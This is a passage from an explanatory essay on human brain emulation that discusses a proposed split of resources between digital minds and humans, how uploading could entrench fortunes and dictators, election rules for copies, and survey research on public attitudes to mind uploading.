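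One proposed compromise would give digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total happiness, this is almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans could also do very well if the economy grew enough, but it would have to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01% of it equalled everything the world produces now. At 3% a year, that would take about 310 years. The compromise therefore depends on the explosive growth that copied workers or AI might bring, and would be a terrible deal for humans without it.

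Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating minds that want to uphold the agreement, so that the majority does not later take the remaining 0.01%. They defend this partly by saying that programmers have to give an AI some preferences, so they may as well choose good ones. That defence fails for emulations, which already have their source's preferences. Making Ruth loyal to the agreement would mean altering an adult's preferences without her consent.

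*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper confuses the claim that a single digital mind might benefit more from resources than any human does with the claim that digital minds might outweigh humans because there are so many of them. Only the second claim clearly applies to emulations. Unedited emulated people would have ordinary human pleasures and needs, so their political claims would rest mainly on their numbers.

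### Who could afford to live on

Even if uploading were legal for everyone, few people could pay for it. Many could save or insure for the cost of storing a brain, but running an emulation at today's estimated cost would take a fund of about $7 billion earning 5% a year. If running it cost $20 an hour, the fund would still have to be about $3.5 million. A few people would probably pay in advance, while many more would be stored and depend on someone else to wake them. A company might offer to run them in return for work, which would give it great power over people who could not leave.

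Death now breaks up large fortunes through inheritance and estate taxes. A $1 billion fortune growing by 5% a year would reach about $130 billion after a century. If it passed to heirs every 30 years or so and the government took 40% each time, it would reach about $28 billion. A billionaire whose emulation legally counted as the same person would never leave an estate to tax. Governments could instead tax large fortunes every few decades, whether or not the owner had died, but they would have to start before the owners became powerful enough to block the tax.

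Emulation could also help dictators stay in power. Spain held free elections within two years of the death of its dictator, Francisco Franco, in 1975. An emulated dictator might never die, and an army of loyal copies could protect him from a coup.

Democracies would also need to revise their term limits. The American constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. If a copy were legally a new person, a popular president could leave office and have a copy run for it. A safer rule would count the terms of a person and all their copies together. Someone who has been copied might reasonably want the law to treat the copies as one person in elections and as separate people in murder cases, and the law could do both.

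### What the public thinks of uploading

Michael Laakasuo's team in Finland has done most of the research on public attitudes to mind uploading. Its four online studies, published in 2018, had a total of 952 participants and used a story about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer. People who cared more about purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn the transfer. Fans of science fiction were much more likely to approve. So were people who feared death or condemned suicide, which suggests that some participants saw uploading as a way to stay alive.

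In a later online study of 1,007 people, the team found that those who believed in an afterlife, or felt that their lives mattered, were less likely to approve of uploading. These studies show which attitudes go together, but they cannot show how many people in any country would accept uploading, because the participants were not a representative sample. The stories also described a successful transfer, so doubts about the technology had little chance to affect the answers.

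Surveys on related subjects are larger but less relevant. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would help healthy people think better, and 56% said widespread use would be bad for society, against 13% who said good. In surveys that the Sentience Institute ran in 2021 and 2023, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI. Neither result is strong evidence of how people would view Ruth, who would be more than a person with an implant and might seem more deserving than an AI system.

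Laakasuo's team also found that people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, were more likely to approve of uploading. If they were also more likely to volunteer, they could be overrepresented among the first emulated people, whose copies might later hold much of the power. However, approving of uploading in a story is much easier than accepting a destructive scan, and nobody has shown that people who approve would also volunteer.
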